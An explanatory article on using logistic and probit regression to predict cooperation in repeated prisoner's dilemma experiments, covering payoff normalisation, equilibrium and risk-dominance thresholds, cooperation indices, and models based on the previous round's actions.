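# Logistic-regression models of cooperation in repeated games, and how well they predict behaviour in new games

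## Repeated prisoner's dilemmas and logistic regression

A logistic-regression model of cooperation estimates the probability that a person playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma will cooperate in a given round. Its inputs are features of the game, such as the payoffs and the chance of another round, and usually also both players' choices in the previous round. Researchers fit these models to the choices of paid volunteers in laboratory experiments. Predicting how people will behave in a game that nobody has run yet, with different payoffs or more expected rounds, is harder than fitting data from existing games. Anyone who wants to design rules that help people cooperate needs such predictions.

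### The game

In a prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment, either to cooperate or to defect. Four numbers describe what each can earn. A player who defects on a cooperator gets T, the temptation payoff. Two cooperators get R each (the reward) and two defectors get P each (the punishment). A player who cooperates while the other defects gets S, the sucker's payoff. The economist Pedro Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), used the following table in one of his experiments, with 200 points worth a dollar:

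| Points for the row player | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 75 | S = 10 |
| **Defect** | T = 100 | P = 45 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma because T > R > P > S. Defecting earns a player 100 points instead of 75 if the other player cooperates, and 45 instead of 10 if the other player defects. Yet both players earn less if they both defect (45 each) than if they both cooperate (75 each). *Predicting Human Cooperation* (Nay and Vorobeychik, 2016) gives the example of a rural community that shares a drinking-water system. Each member does best if somebody else pays for the upkeep, but the system breaks down if most members reason that way.

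Researchers usually add a second condition, 2R > T + S, which matters only when the same two people play more than once. Without it, a pair could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. In the table above, each player earns 150 points every two rounds if both always cooperate, compared with 110 if they take turns.

### Repetition and the chance of another round

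One play of the game is a round, and the whole series of rounds between the same two people is a supergame. Participants in an experiment typically play several supergames in sequence, each with a different partner and a random length (Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer 2022, *Match length realization and cooperation in indefinitely repeated games*). Experiments usually set the length by random termination, which Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced in 1978. After every round, the supergame continues with a known probability δ and otherwise stops. In Dal Bó's sessions, a participant rolled a four-sided die in front of everyone to determine whether the supergame continued.

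The same δ does duty for patience. Theorists usually study games that never end, in which players care less about later payoffs, so that a point one round from now is worth only δ of a point today. In the laboratory nobody has to be impatient. A payoff k rounds ahead arrives only if the supergame lasts that long, which happens with probability δ^k, and a player who cares only about expected earnings will therefore give it the weight δ^k. Expected earnings come to

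(round 1 payoff) + δ × (round 2 payoff) + δ² × (round 3 payoff) + …

which is the sum that a patient player with discount factor δ would maximise in the endless game. Put 1 in place of every payoff and the sum becomes the expected number of rounds, 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). That makes one round at δ = 0, two at 1/2, four at 3/4 and ten at 0.9. The expectation does not shrink as play goes on. Someone who has reached the tenth round at δ = 3/4 can still expect four rounds, counting that one.

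*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) considers several reasons why laboratory games might not match the theory. People might misjudge the odds that a game continues, but when Dal Bó asked participants how many rounds to expect, the average answers were 1.96 and 3.81, close to the correct 2 and 4. People might also care about risk, but the paper found no robust evidence that attitudes to risk change behaviour in these games when cooperation is an equilibrium. An objection that is harder to answer is that no experiment can last forever. Participants know this, so they may act on a different δ from the one announced. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore put more trust in comparisons between treatments (the sets of rules and parameters under which people play) than in analyses that depend on the exact value of δ, as a regression does.

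Cooperation also seems to depend on how experimenters implement δ. *Infinitely repeated games in the laboratory* (Fréchette and Yuksel, 2016) compared standard random termination with three methods that separate the discount factor from the expected number of rounds, for instance by first shrinking the payoffs over a fixed number of rounds. The standard method produced the most cooperation. A model fitted to data from one method may therefore make somewhat inaccurate predictions for another, even at the same δ.

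In a game of fixed length, both players know which round is the last, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. That leaves no later cooperation to protect in the round before, and by the same reasoning cooperation unravels back to the first round. Dal Bó ran fixed-length games as controls, with lengths equal to the expected lengths under the die. With four rounds fixed, 35% of first-round choices were cooperative, against 46% with δ = 3/4. By the fourth round the figures were 11% and 35%. The expected number of rounds is therefore not enough to describe a game. The unravelling is also gradual. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) found that people in fixed-length games come to cooperate conditionally up to some threshold round, and that the first defection moves earlier as they gain experience.

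### Why theory gives no single answer

Suppose δ = 3/4 and the other player uses a strategy called Grim, which cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for good. With the payoffs in the table, cooperating throughout earns 75 points in each of four expected rounds, or 300. Defecting at once earns 100 points and then 45 in each of three expected further rounds, or 235. If both players use Grim, neither gains by switching strategy alone, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

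If the other player always defects, defecting in every round also earns 180 points on average, and each round of cooperation lowers that total because it pays 10 points instead of 45. Mutual defection is therefore also an equilibrium, however high δ is. *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* (Fudenberg and Karreskog, 2022) notes that repetition can add equilibria to those of the one-shot game but cannot remove any. It can add a great many, which the economist Jean Tirole called "an embarrassment of riches". The folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least as much as they could guarantee themselves on their own, though how patient they must be depends on the payoffs.

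Economists often choose among these equilibria by assuming that people will settle on the most cooperative one. Fudenberg and Karreskog call this a poor fit for laboratory behaviour, and Dal Bó's results for the game worked through above support them. Once participants had played a few supergames, both players cooperated in 26% of rounds, both defected in 48%, and one defected while the other cooperated in the remaining 26%. Each of these outcomes can occur in some equilibrium at δ = 3/4, but the theory does not predict how often each will occur. Because of this ambiguity, Nay and Vorobeychik turn to experiments and estimate from the data how often people cooperate under given conditions.

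### What the data look like

In laboratory data, choices are nested within rounds, rounds within supergames, supergames within sessions, and sessions within treatments. A session is one sitting of an experiment, whose participants interact only with one another. For example, an experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette published in 2011 had six treatments of three sessions each, with 38 to 50 participants per treatment. In some experiments, sessions are not nested within treatments. Each of Dal Bó's earlier sessions, for instance, went through three treatments in turn. When Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled such experiments for their survey, they kept only the choices made before the first change of treatment, so that habits from one game would not affect choices in the next.

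A regression represents all this as a table with one row per choice. The three rows below are invented, and all have T = 100 and S = 10.

| Session | Player | Supergame | Round | R | P | δ | Own last choice | Partner's last choice | Cooperated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 75 | 45 | 0.75 | none | none | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 75 | 45 | 0.75 | C | D | 0 |
| 6 | 31 | 3 | 4 | 65 | 35 | 0.50 | D | D | 0 |

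The model predicts the last column. Player 7 opened with cooperation, then defected after the other player defected. First rounds have no history, so a model that relies on the previous round needs another way to handle them.

The rows of the table are not independent, because each person makes many choices and the people in a session react to one another. The textbook version of logistic regression assumes independent observations. The columns that describe the game also vary very little. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey pools 157,170 choices by 2,415 people, but those choices come from only 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. The sample is huge for learning how people respond to a partner's defection, but it is closer to 32 data points for learning how cooperation changes from one game to another, which is what prediction in new games depends on.

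### From a weighted sum to a probability

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2024), in *Logistic Regression*, gives two reasons not to model a probability, such as the probability of cooperating, as a weighted sum of the predictors. A weighted sum has no upper or lower limit, so for some games it would yield a "probability" of 1.2 or −0.1. Also, a probability close to 0 or 1 is often harder to shift than one near the middle, and a weighted sum cannot reproduce that.

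Logistic regression applies the weighted sum to the log-odds instead. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3, or three to one. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 when p is 0.5, and they can take any value from minus infinity to plus infinity, which makes them a safe target for a sum without limits:

log(p/(1 − p)) = z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

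The x's are the predictors and the b's are the weights, or coefficients. Software chooses the weights that make the observed choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Solving for p gives the logistic function, an S-shaped curve:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Every prediction now lies between 0 and 1, even for a game unlike those in the data. As Shalizi remarks, the predictions can still be wrong, but they are no longer certain to be wrong.

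A coefficient is the change in log-odds when its predictor rises by one unit and the other predictors are held constant. Raising e to the power of the coefficient gives the odds ratio, which is the factor by which that one-unit rise multiplies the odds (Sidebotham and Jones, 2026, *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 7*).

Suppose a model had a constant of −3 and weights of 2 for δ, 1.5 for the player's own cooperation in the last round and 1 for the partner's. (These numbers are as invented as the rows.) For the second row of the table,

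z = −3 + 2 × 0.75 + 1.5 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0

and the probability of cooperating is 0.5. Had the partner cooperated as well, z would be 1 and the probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 0.73. The odds would have risen from 1 to 2.72. Now take a player whose probability of cooperating already stands at 0.95, which means odds of 19 and log-odds of 2.94. Adding the same 1 to the log-odds again multiplies the odds by 2.72, this time to about 52, and the probability becomes 0.98. One coefficient has moved the first player by 23 percentage points and the second by 3.

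The effect of a coefficient in percentage points therefore depends on how likely the player already was to cooperate. The same weight on δ can mean a large effect in a game where people are split and almost none where nearly everyone already cooperates. The size of a coefficient also depends on the variable's units. The weight of 2 for δ describes a move from 0 to 1, while a realistic move from 0.5 to 0.75 adds only 0.5 to the log-odds. A weight on R would be 200 times as large with payoffs in dollars as with payoffs in Dal Bó's points, so researchers need to put payoffs on a common scale before pooling experiments that used different currencies.

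Much of the evidence from economics uses probit regression, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve. Rodríguez notes in *Other Choices of Link* that the two give very similar results for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, but that logistic coefficients are larger by a factor of roughly 1.8. Dal Bó and Fréchette report a probit coefficient of 1.30 for δ in first-round choices of the seventh supergame, which corresponds to a logistic coefficient of about 2.4.

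## Turning payoffs and the continuation probability into predictors

A regression could take T, R, P, S and δ as five separate predictors, but the four payoffs reduce to two numbers if people ignore the scale on which an experimenter states them. Researchers therefore usually work with those two numbers and δ, and often combine all three into a single index. The choice of predictors matters most for new games, because models that fit the existing treatments about equally well can give different predictions for a game with unusual payoffs.

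### From four payoffs to two numbers

Suppose an experimenter adds 10 points to every payoff in the table. Both players earn 10 more points in each round whatever they do. Their choices don't affect how long the supergame lasts, so the expected earnings of every strategy rise by the same amount. If the experimenter doubles all the payoffs, every strategy earns twice as much and the best one stays the best. A player who cares only about expected earnings has no reason to react to either change.

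Researchers are therefore free to choose the zero and the unit of the payoff scale. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in their survey, subtract P from each payoff and divide by R − P, which turns P into 0 and R into 1. Two numbers remain:

g = (T − R)/(R − P) and l = (P − S)/(R − P)

Here g is the gain from defecting on a cooperator and l is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both are measured in units of R − P, each player's extra payoff from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. On this scale, with P at 0 and R at 1, T is 1 + g and S is −l, and the condition 2R > T + S becomes g < 1 + l.

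People might still care about the original scale. They could take a game for dollars more seriously than a game for cents, or react differently when the worst payoff is a loss. To check, Dal Bó and Fréchette controlled for the number they had subtracted in each treatment and the number they had divided by in their regression of first-round choices. Neither was statistically significant in supergames 1, 7 or 15. They also cite Kagel and Schley (2013), who found that stating payoffs in cents instead of dollars made no difference to cooperation. With only 32 treatments, the regression could miss a moderate effect, and all of this evidence comes from laboratory games with small stakes.

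Other pairs of numbers carry the same information. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, sets S to 0 and P to 1 and lets T and R vary. Nay and Vorobeychik use two ratios:

r1 = (R − P)/(T − S) and r2 = (R − S)/(T − S)

It helps to picture the four payoffs on a line that runs from S up to T. P and R divide the line into three gaps. The middle gap, from P to R, takes up a share r1 of the whole line, and the bottom and middle gaps together take up a share r2. In every prisoner's dilemma, then, 0 < r1 < r2 < 1, and the condition 2R > T + S means that r2 is above one half. On the scale of g and l the whole line has length 1 + g + l, the middle gap has length 1 and the bottom gap has length l, which gives the conversions

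r1 = 1/(1 + g + l) and r2 = (1 + l)/(1 + g + l)

and, in the other direction, g = (1 − r2)/r1 and l = r2/r1 − 1.

The ratio r1 is much older than the economic experiments. Psychologists know it as an index of cooperation and usually credit it to Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah, whose book on the prisoner's dilemma appeared in 1965. They expected people to cooperate more when the benefit of cooperating together is large compared with the full range of payoffs. The index does not include δ, but it is closely related to a threshold for δ that economists derived decades later.

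### Two thresholds for δ

*The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) includes a treatment with T = 50, R = 40, P = 25, S = 12 and δ = 3/4. Here R − P is 15, so g is 10/15, or 0.67, and l is 13/15, or 0.87. The expected number of rounds is four.

Consider again a player who is certain that the other player uses Grim. Cooperating throughout earns 1 in every round, which makes 1/(1 − δ) on average. Defecting earns 1 + g in the first round and 0 from then on. Cooperating is at least as good if

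1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, or equivalently δ ≥ g/(1 + g)

This is the equilibrium threshold. Below it, mutual cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, since no strategy punishes a defection more harshly than Grim does. In the example, the threshold is 0.67/1.67 = 0.40, well below the actual δ of 0.75. The threshold does not depend on the loss l, because a player certain of meeting Grim never expects to cooperate with a defector.

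Real participants have no such certainty. Economists capture their doubt with a simplified game in which each player picks either Grim or Always Defect at the start. Let p be the probability that the other player picks Grim. The expected earnings are

Grim: p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)l

Always Defect: p(1 + g)

A strategy is risk dominant, in the terminology of John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, if it is the better reply to an opponent who is equally likely to pick either strategy. Setting p to one half and multiplying by two, Grim is at least as good if

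1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g + l, or equivalently δ ≥ (g + l)/(1 + g + l)

The even odds are a convention, and Fudenberg and Karreskog stress that they do not mean them as a realistic description of what players believe. In the example, Grim earns 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 0.87 = 1.57 against an opponent equally likely to play Grim or Always Defect, and Always Defect earns 0.5 × 1.67 = 0.83. The risk-dominance threshold is 1.53/2.53 = 0.61, so δ = 0.75 exceeds it too, though by less. Replacing Grim with tit-for-tat (which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move) would give the same threshold, because the two strategies earn the same against themselves and against Always Defect.

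The right-hand side of the condition 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g + l equals 1/r1, so the risk-dominance threshold for δ is 1 − r1. Equivalently, cooperation is risk dominant when the expected number of rounds, 1/(1 − δ), is at least (T − S)/(R − P). In the example, the expected number is four and the required minimum is 2.53.

Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived the same threshold from properties that a rule for predicting cooperation ought to have, and showed that only one rule has them all. In Breitmoser's summary of these axioms, the rule must not depend on the scale or origin of payoffs, must favour cooperation more as δ rises, and must predict defection if S is low enough. It must also treat the payoff differences R − P, T − R and P − S as separate terms in a sum, with the same weight on T − R as on P − S. This last requirement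 largely determines the form of the rule, which compares the gain from cooperation in the expected further rounds, δ/(1 − δ) × (R − P), with the sum of the temptation to defect and the loss from being exploited. In the example, the gain is 3 × 15 = 45 points and the sum is 10 + 13 = 23.

In *Prisoners' other Dilemma*, Blonski and Spagnolo (2015) later connected the axioms with risk dominance by comparing each cooperative equilibrium with the safe one in which everybody defects. The two derivations agree, but this does not show that people follow the rule. In particular, data can contradict the assumption of equal weights.

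### Three indices

A threshold divides games into two groups, while a regression can also use the distance from the threshold. Subtracting the equilibrium threshold from δ gives one such index, which ignores l. Subtracting the risk-dominance threshold gives the index that Fudenberg and Karreskog call ΔRD:

ΔRD = δ − (g + l)/(1 + g + l) = δ + r1 − 1

Adding ΔRD to a logistic regression that already contains δ and r1 therefore adds no information, and the software cannot estimate the three weights separately. Using ΔRD alone is equivalent to fitting b₀ + b₁δ + b₂r1 with b₁ and b₂ forced to be equal. Estimating b₁ and b₂ separately lets a researcher test whether δ and r1 trade off one for one, as ΔRD implies.

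Dal Bó and Fréchette prefer a third index, which measures how sure a player has to be of the other's cooperation. Going back to the earnings of Grim and Always Defect, one can leave δ as it is and solve for the p at which the two strategies earn the same:

p* = (1 − δ)l / (1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − l))

A player who thinks the other player will choose Grim with probability below p* does better with Always Defect. The range of beliefs from 0 to p* is called the "basin of attraction" of Always Defect, and its size is p*. The size is one half at the risk-dominance threshold and shrinks as δ rises. Where cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, Dal Bó and Fréchette set the size to 1, because Always Defect is the better choice whatever a player believes. In the example the size is 0.27, so a player who thinks the chance of meeting a cooperator is above 27% does better by cooperating.

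| Measure | Formula | Value for g = 0.67, l = 0.87, δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | 1/(1 + g + l) | 0.39 |
| r2 | (1 + l)/(1 + g + l) | 0.74 |
| Equilibrium threshold | g/(1 + g) | 0.40 |
| δ minus equilibrium threshold | δ − g/(1 + g) | 0.35 |
| Risk-dominance threshold | 1 − r1 | 0.61 |
| ΔRD | δ + r1 − 1 | 0.14 |
| Basin of Always Defect | p* | 0.27 |

Participants in this treatment cooperated in 61% of first rounds.

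### Cooperation above and below the thresholds

Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey gives the following rates of first-round cooperation in the pooled experiments.

| Treatments | Supergame 1 | Supergame 7 | Supergame 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ below the equilibrium threshold | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| δ above the equilibrium threshold | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| δ below the risk-dominance threshold | 36% | 16% | 20% |
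| δ above the risk-dominance threshold | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Both thresholds separate high from low cooperation, and the separation grows once people have some experience. The last column is less reliable because only 14 of the 32 treatments lasted for 15 supergames. The gaps are somewhat smaller when each treatment in each paper counts as a single observation, which stops the largest experiments from dominating. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's robustness checks, the risk-dominance gap in supergame 7 falls from 40 percentage points to 34 with this weighting. It is 33 points when they leave out their own experiments.

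The two thresholds look almost equally useful in the table because most of the games above the equilibrium threshold are also above the risk-dominance threshold. Fudenberg and Karreskog separated them in a larger collection of 161 sessions. Across all rounds, people cooperated 10.5% of the time where δ was below both thresholds, 18.6% where it was between them and 53.6% where it was above both. Making cooperation an equilibrium therefore seems to have little effect unless cooperation is also risk dominant.

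Even then, cooperation is far from certain. The survey includes two treatments with δ = 0.875 in which cooperation is risk dominant. In one, with g and l both 0.33, 86% of participants cooperated in the first round of the seventh supergame. In the other, with g = 0.5 and l = 3.5, only about a third did. ΔRD is 0.475 in the first game and 0.075 in the second, so a model that uses the distance from the threshold can at least predict different cooperation rates for the two games.

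Some people also cooperate in games where neither threshold gives them a reason to. Kartal and Müller (2018), in *A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation*, explain this with a model in which people differ in how much they like cooperating and cannot observe each other's tastes. A person with a strong taste for cooperation may cooperate at a δ too low for somebody who cares only about money. If people have different cut-offs, the cooperation rate in a group should rise gradually as the game becomes more favourable to cooperation. The smooth curve of a logistic regression fits this pattern better than a sudden jump at one threshold.

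### How cooperation changes with each index

The survey's index regressions are probit models of first-round choices. In each one, the effect of the index can differ above and below a threshold, which in the basin regression is risk dominance. The results below are marginal effects, restated as the percentage-point change in the cooperation rate when the index rises by 0.1.

| Index | Side of the threshold | Supergame 7 | Supergame 15 |
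|---|---|---|---|
| δ minus equilibrium threshold | below | +5.7 | −3.5 (not significant) |
| δ minus equilibrium threshold | above | +7.5 | +9.8 |
| ΔRD | below | +2.4 | +2.4 (not significant) |
| ΔRD | above | +10.3 | +16.8 |
| Basin of Always Defect | not risk dominant | −4.3 (weak) | −3.4 (not significant) |
| Basin of Always Defect | risk dominant | −9.0 | −11.4 |

In supergame 7, cooperation responds to ΔRD about four times as strongly above the risk-dominance threshold as below it. The slopes differ (p < 0.0001) even though the probit's S-shaped curve already allows for smaller changes when cooperation is near zero. Cooperation also seems to jump by about 11 percentage points at the threshold.

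The kink holds up in some robustness checks but not all. It remains when each treatment in a paper counts once. When Dal Bó and Fréchette drop their own data, it remains in supergame 7 but disappears in supergame 15, where only six treatments are left. The kink is weaker when the regression compares only treatments within the same paper. In supergame 7, the slopes are then 0.80 above the threshold and 0.51 below, and the difference is no longer significant (p = 0.14), although it is in supergame 15. For the basin of attraction, the evidence of a kink is weak even in the main regressions, with p-values of 0.30 and 0.10.

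### Choosing between ΔRD and the basin of attraction

The distance from the equilibrium threshold is the weakest of the three indices because it leaves out l, which clearly affects cooperation. The other two are harder to choose between because games with a high ΔRD nearly always have a small basin; the correlation is −0.92 in the survey's data for supergame 7. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that the data cannot support a robust comparison, which they attribute to the treatments that past experimenters chose.

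They favour the basin on theoretical grounds. ΔRD measures the distance to the threshold in units of δ, but the theory gives no reason to prefer δ to g or l, and measuring the distance in either of those could rank the same games differently. The size of the basin is a probability with a direct meaning for the player. Fudenberg and Karreskog, who care mainly about prediction, got slightly less accurate predictions when they used the basin in place of ΔRD.

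Dal Bó and Fréchette's six 2011 treatments, which all have T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, show where the indices conflict. The cooperation rates are for first rounds across all supergames.

| R | δ | δ minus equilibrium threshold | ΔRD | Basin of Always Defect | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | −0.22 | −0.32 | 1.00 | 10% |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.72 | 19% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.07 | 0.81 | 26% |
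| 48 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 39% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 61% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 85% |

Only ΔRD ranks all six treatments in the order of their cooperation rates. The basin reverses one pair (the second and third rows), and the distance from the equilibrium threshold reverses two. This is weak evidence for ΔRD. Cooperation rates in the pair that the basin reverses differ by only seven percentage points. Sessions with δ = 0.5 also included many more supergames, so their averages contain more play by experienced people.

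One-shot games give another small reason to doubt the basin as a predictor. When δ = 0, cooperation is never an equilibrium, so the basin is 1 whatever the payoffs are. A model with the basin as its only predictor therefore predicts the same cooperation rate for all six one-shot treatments in the survey, but the actual rates in the seventh game ranged from 5% to 42%. ΔRD does vary among these treatments, from about −0.3 to −0.8.

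An experiment could test which of the two indices better predicts cooperation by comparing two games with δ = 0.6, one with g = 0.9 and l = 0.1 and the other with g = 0.1 and l = 0.9. In both games g + l is 1, so ΔRD is 0.1 and a model based on ΔRD predicts equal cooperation. The basin of Always Defect is 0.14 in the first game and 0.39 in the second. If the basin is the better index, people should cooperate noticeably more in the first game, where the temptation to defect is larger but the loss from being exploited is smaller.

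### What a single index leaves out

ΔRD depends on the payoffs only through r1, so it cannot distinguish an unfavourable game with a large temptation from one with a large loss from being exploited. A regression that also includes r2 can distinguish the two invented games, because r2 is 0.55 in the first and 0.95 in the second.

Whether this matters depends on whether g and l should have equal weight. The survey's regressions with separate terms for g, l and δ give mixed results. In supergame 7, the probit coefficients are −0.33 for g and −0.23 for l. Comparing only treatments within the same paper reverses the order, to −0.26 and −0.37. A linear regression with one observation per treatment and paper gives nearly identical effects, at about nine percentage points per unit. Equal weights look like a reasonable approximation, but the data are also consistent with a fairly large difference.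 In a further regression that contains the basin and both thresholds, a higher l still lowers cooperation by about four percentage points per unit, while g and δ have no clear effect of their own, so the index seems to miss something about the loss from being exploited.

Using ΔRD alone may reduce predictive accuracy only modestly. Fudenberg and Karreskog predicted average cooperation rates in sessions they had not used to fit their models. A linear regression on ΔRD had 63% less squared error than predicting the same rate for every session. The best of their machine-learning methods, which used g, l, δ, session length and various combinations of these, had 72% less. The typical errors were about 14 and 12 percentage points, respectively. Part of the improvement presumably came from including session length rather than from using the payoffs better.

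### Straight lines, kinks and interactions

The predictions of a model that is linear in log-odds depend on how the payoffs enter it. When g is 1, a model linear in l predicts the same drop in log-odds when l rises from 1 to 2 as from 7 to 8. In a model linear in r1, the first change matters about seven times as much as the second, because r1 falls from 0.33 to 0.25 in the first and from 0.11 to 0.10 in the second. Few experiments have used a high l, so the two models can fit the same data similarly but give very different forecasts for a game where being exploited causes a severe loss. The ratios are perhaps the safer choice, since they always lie between 0 and 1.

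Another advantage of using r1 is that the risk-dominance threshold becomes a straight line, δ + r1 = 1, which an additive logistic model can represent exactly. In terms of g, l and δ, the threshold is a curved surface, which the model can represent only with extra terms.

In the six treatments from 2011, raising δ from 0.5 to 0.75 increased first-round cooperation by 16 percentage points when R was 32, by 42 points when it was 40 and by 46 points when it was 48. A linear model with separate, additive terms for δ and the payoffs would predict the same percentage-point increase in all three cases. A logistic model with those terms would predict the same increase in log-odds. The actual increases in log-odds were 1.15, 1.92 and 2.19, which are closer together but still not equal, so the S-shape of the logistic curve explains much of the difference but not all of it.

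There are two common repairs. One is an interaction, such as the product of δ and r1, which lets the effect of δ grow as mutual cooperation becomes more valuable. The other is a kink at the risk-dominance threshold:

log-odds = b₀ + b₁ΔRD + b₂max(0, ΔRD)

The last term is zero below the threshold, so the slope is b₁ there and b₁ + b₂ above it. With R = 32 the change in δ takes place entirely below the threshold, with R = 40 it crosses the threshold, and with R = 48 it is entirely above. A kink therefore predicts that the increase in cooperation grows with R, as observed. An interaction predicts the same pattern, so both would suit the six treatments, and six data points are too few to distinguish them.

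A third option is to fit a curve, as Dal Bó and Fréchette did in their 2011 paper when they regressed first-round choices in the last supergame of each session on the size of the basin and its square. For a previous supergame of average length, their coefficients imply that cooperation falls from 93% to 79% as the basin grows from 0.16 to 0.27, but only from 15% to 10% as it grows from 0.72 to 0.81. The squared term was not statistically significant by itself.

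Whether to add nonlinear terms depends on the games to be predicted. If all of them are well above the risk-dominance threshold, a straight line fitted to similar games may be good enough. If they lie on both sides of the threshold, a straight line is likely to overstate the effect of improving a very unfavourable game and understate the effect of improving a fairly favourable one. But with only a few dozen treatments, an extra term's estimated coefficient may depend on two or three unusual games, and the term can then improve the fit while making predictions for new games worse.

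## The previous round as a predictor

Payoffs and δ stay the same throughout a supergame, so a model that uses only these predictors gives the same probability of cooperating in every round. From round 2 onwards, players know what both of them did in the previous round, and this predicts their next choice far better than payoffs and δ do. The table covers 232,298 choices from the 161 sessions that Fudenberg and Karreskog collected.

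| Situation | Choices | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 64,830 | 47.1% |
| After CC | 59,436 | 96.6% |
| After CD | 16,704 | 30.6% |
| After DC | 16,704 | 33.2% |
| After DD | 74,624 | 5.2% |

The player's own action comes first, so CD means that the player cooperated and the partner defected. The same round is DC for the partner, so the CD and DC counts are equal. Four out of five choices after round 1 follow CC or DD, and after those outcomes people nearly always repeat their previous action.

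### A separate equation for round 1

More than a quarter of the choices in the table come from first rounds, which have no previous round. Filling in the missing choices with zeros makes the model treat round 1 like a round after mutual defection (DD), although the actual cooperation rate is 47% in round 1 and 5% after DD.

Treating round 1 like a round after CC does not work either, although some theoretical models suggest that people begin as if both players had just cooperated. Breitmoser tested this on the second halves of four experiments and found that people cooperated less in round 1 than after CC in all 17 treatments with enough cooperation for a test. In the least favourable of Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 treatments, the estimated cooperation rates were 6% in round 1 and 80% after CC.

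The usual solution is to fit two equations:

Round 1: log-odds = a₀ + a₁ΔRD

Later rounds: log-odds = b₀ + b₁Own + b₂Other

Own is 1 if the player cooperated in the previous round and 0 otherwise, and Other is the same for the partner. Researchers call these lagged actions. The first equation can use other descriptions of the game, such as r1, r2 and δ, in place of ΔRD, and the second can include them too. A single regression gives the same result as the two equations if it includes an indicator for round 1 and lets every coefficient differ between round 1 and later rounds.

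### Why the two actions do not simply add up

The equation for later rounds is additive, so the partner's cooperation raises the predicted log-odds of cooperation by the same amount whether or not the player cooperated too. The pooled rates show that the effect differs between these two cases.

After DD, the cooperation rate of 5.2% corresponds to log-odds of −2.90, so b₀ = −2.90. After CD the log-odds are −0.82, which is 2.08 higher, so b₁ = 2.08. After DC they are −0.70, which makes b₂ = 2.20. These three outcomes fix all three coefficients, and the equation then gives a prediction for CC:

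−2.90 + 2.08 + 2.20 = 1.38

The predicted cooperation rate after CC is 80%, but the actual rate is 96.6%. The actual odds of cooperating are about 28 to 1, roughly seven times the predicted 4 to 1. Adding up percentage points instead of log-odds would give a prediction of only 59%, so the use of log-odds does not explain the discrepancy.

Fitting the additive equation by maximum likelihood would spread the error over all four outcomes instead of matching three exactly and missing the fourth. With the counts in the table, the fitted cooperation rates are about 94% after CC, 40% after CD, 43% after DC and 3% after DD. The model overstates cooperation after a one-sided defection by nine or ten percentage points.

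Errors of this kind accumulate over a supergame. If both players have just cooperated and each decides independently given the last outcome, the chance that both cooperate in each of the next five rounds is 71% at the actual cooperation rate of 96.6%, but 54% at the additive model's predicted rate of 94%.

Adding the product of the two actions solves the problem:

log-odds = b₀ + b₁Own + b₂Other + b₃(Own × Other)

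The product is 1 only after CC, so b₃ affects only that outcome. Here b₃ is 1.96, the difference (allowing for rounding) between the actual log-odds of 3.35 and the 1.38 that the additive equation predicts. This version is called saturated because it has as many coefficients as there are outcomes, so it can reproduce all four rates exactly.

The product term changes the meaning of the other coefficients. In the saturated model, b₂ is the effect of the partner's cooperation on a player who defected. For a player who cooperated, the effect is b₂ + b₃, or 4.17, which is almost twice as large. Reading b₂ alone as the effect of the partner's cooperation therefore underestimates how much a cooperator responds to the partner.

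### Semi-grim play

The weights on the player's own action and the partner's action, 2.08 and 2.20, are nearly equal. If they were exactly equal, the predicted probability of cooperation would depend only on how many of the two players had cooperated in the previous round. Breitmoser named this pattern semi-grim. A semi-grim player usually cooperates after CC, usually defects after DD, and cooperates with the same intermediate probability after CD and DC. Like Grim, the rule seldom returns to cooperation after mutual defection, but it is milder because it sometimes cooperates after only one player has defected.

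Under semi-grim play, people are as likely to cooperate after being exploited in the previous round (CD) as after exploiting the other player (DC). Tit-for-tat, by contrast, always defects after CD and always cooperates after DC.

Breitmoser's evidence comes from about 37,000 choices by 748 people in 18 treatments. On average, people cooperated roughly 90% of the time after CC, 30% after CD and DC, and 10% after DD. In every treatment with enough cooperation for a test, they cooperated most after CC and least after DD. Breitmoser also noticed a similar pattern in an experiment by Rapoport and Mowshowitz (1966), where the cooperation rate was 81% after CC, 43% after CD, 37% after DC and 22% after DD.

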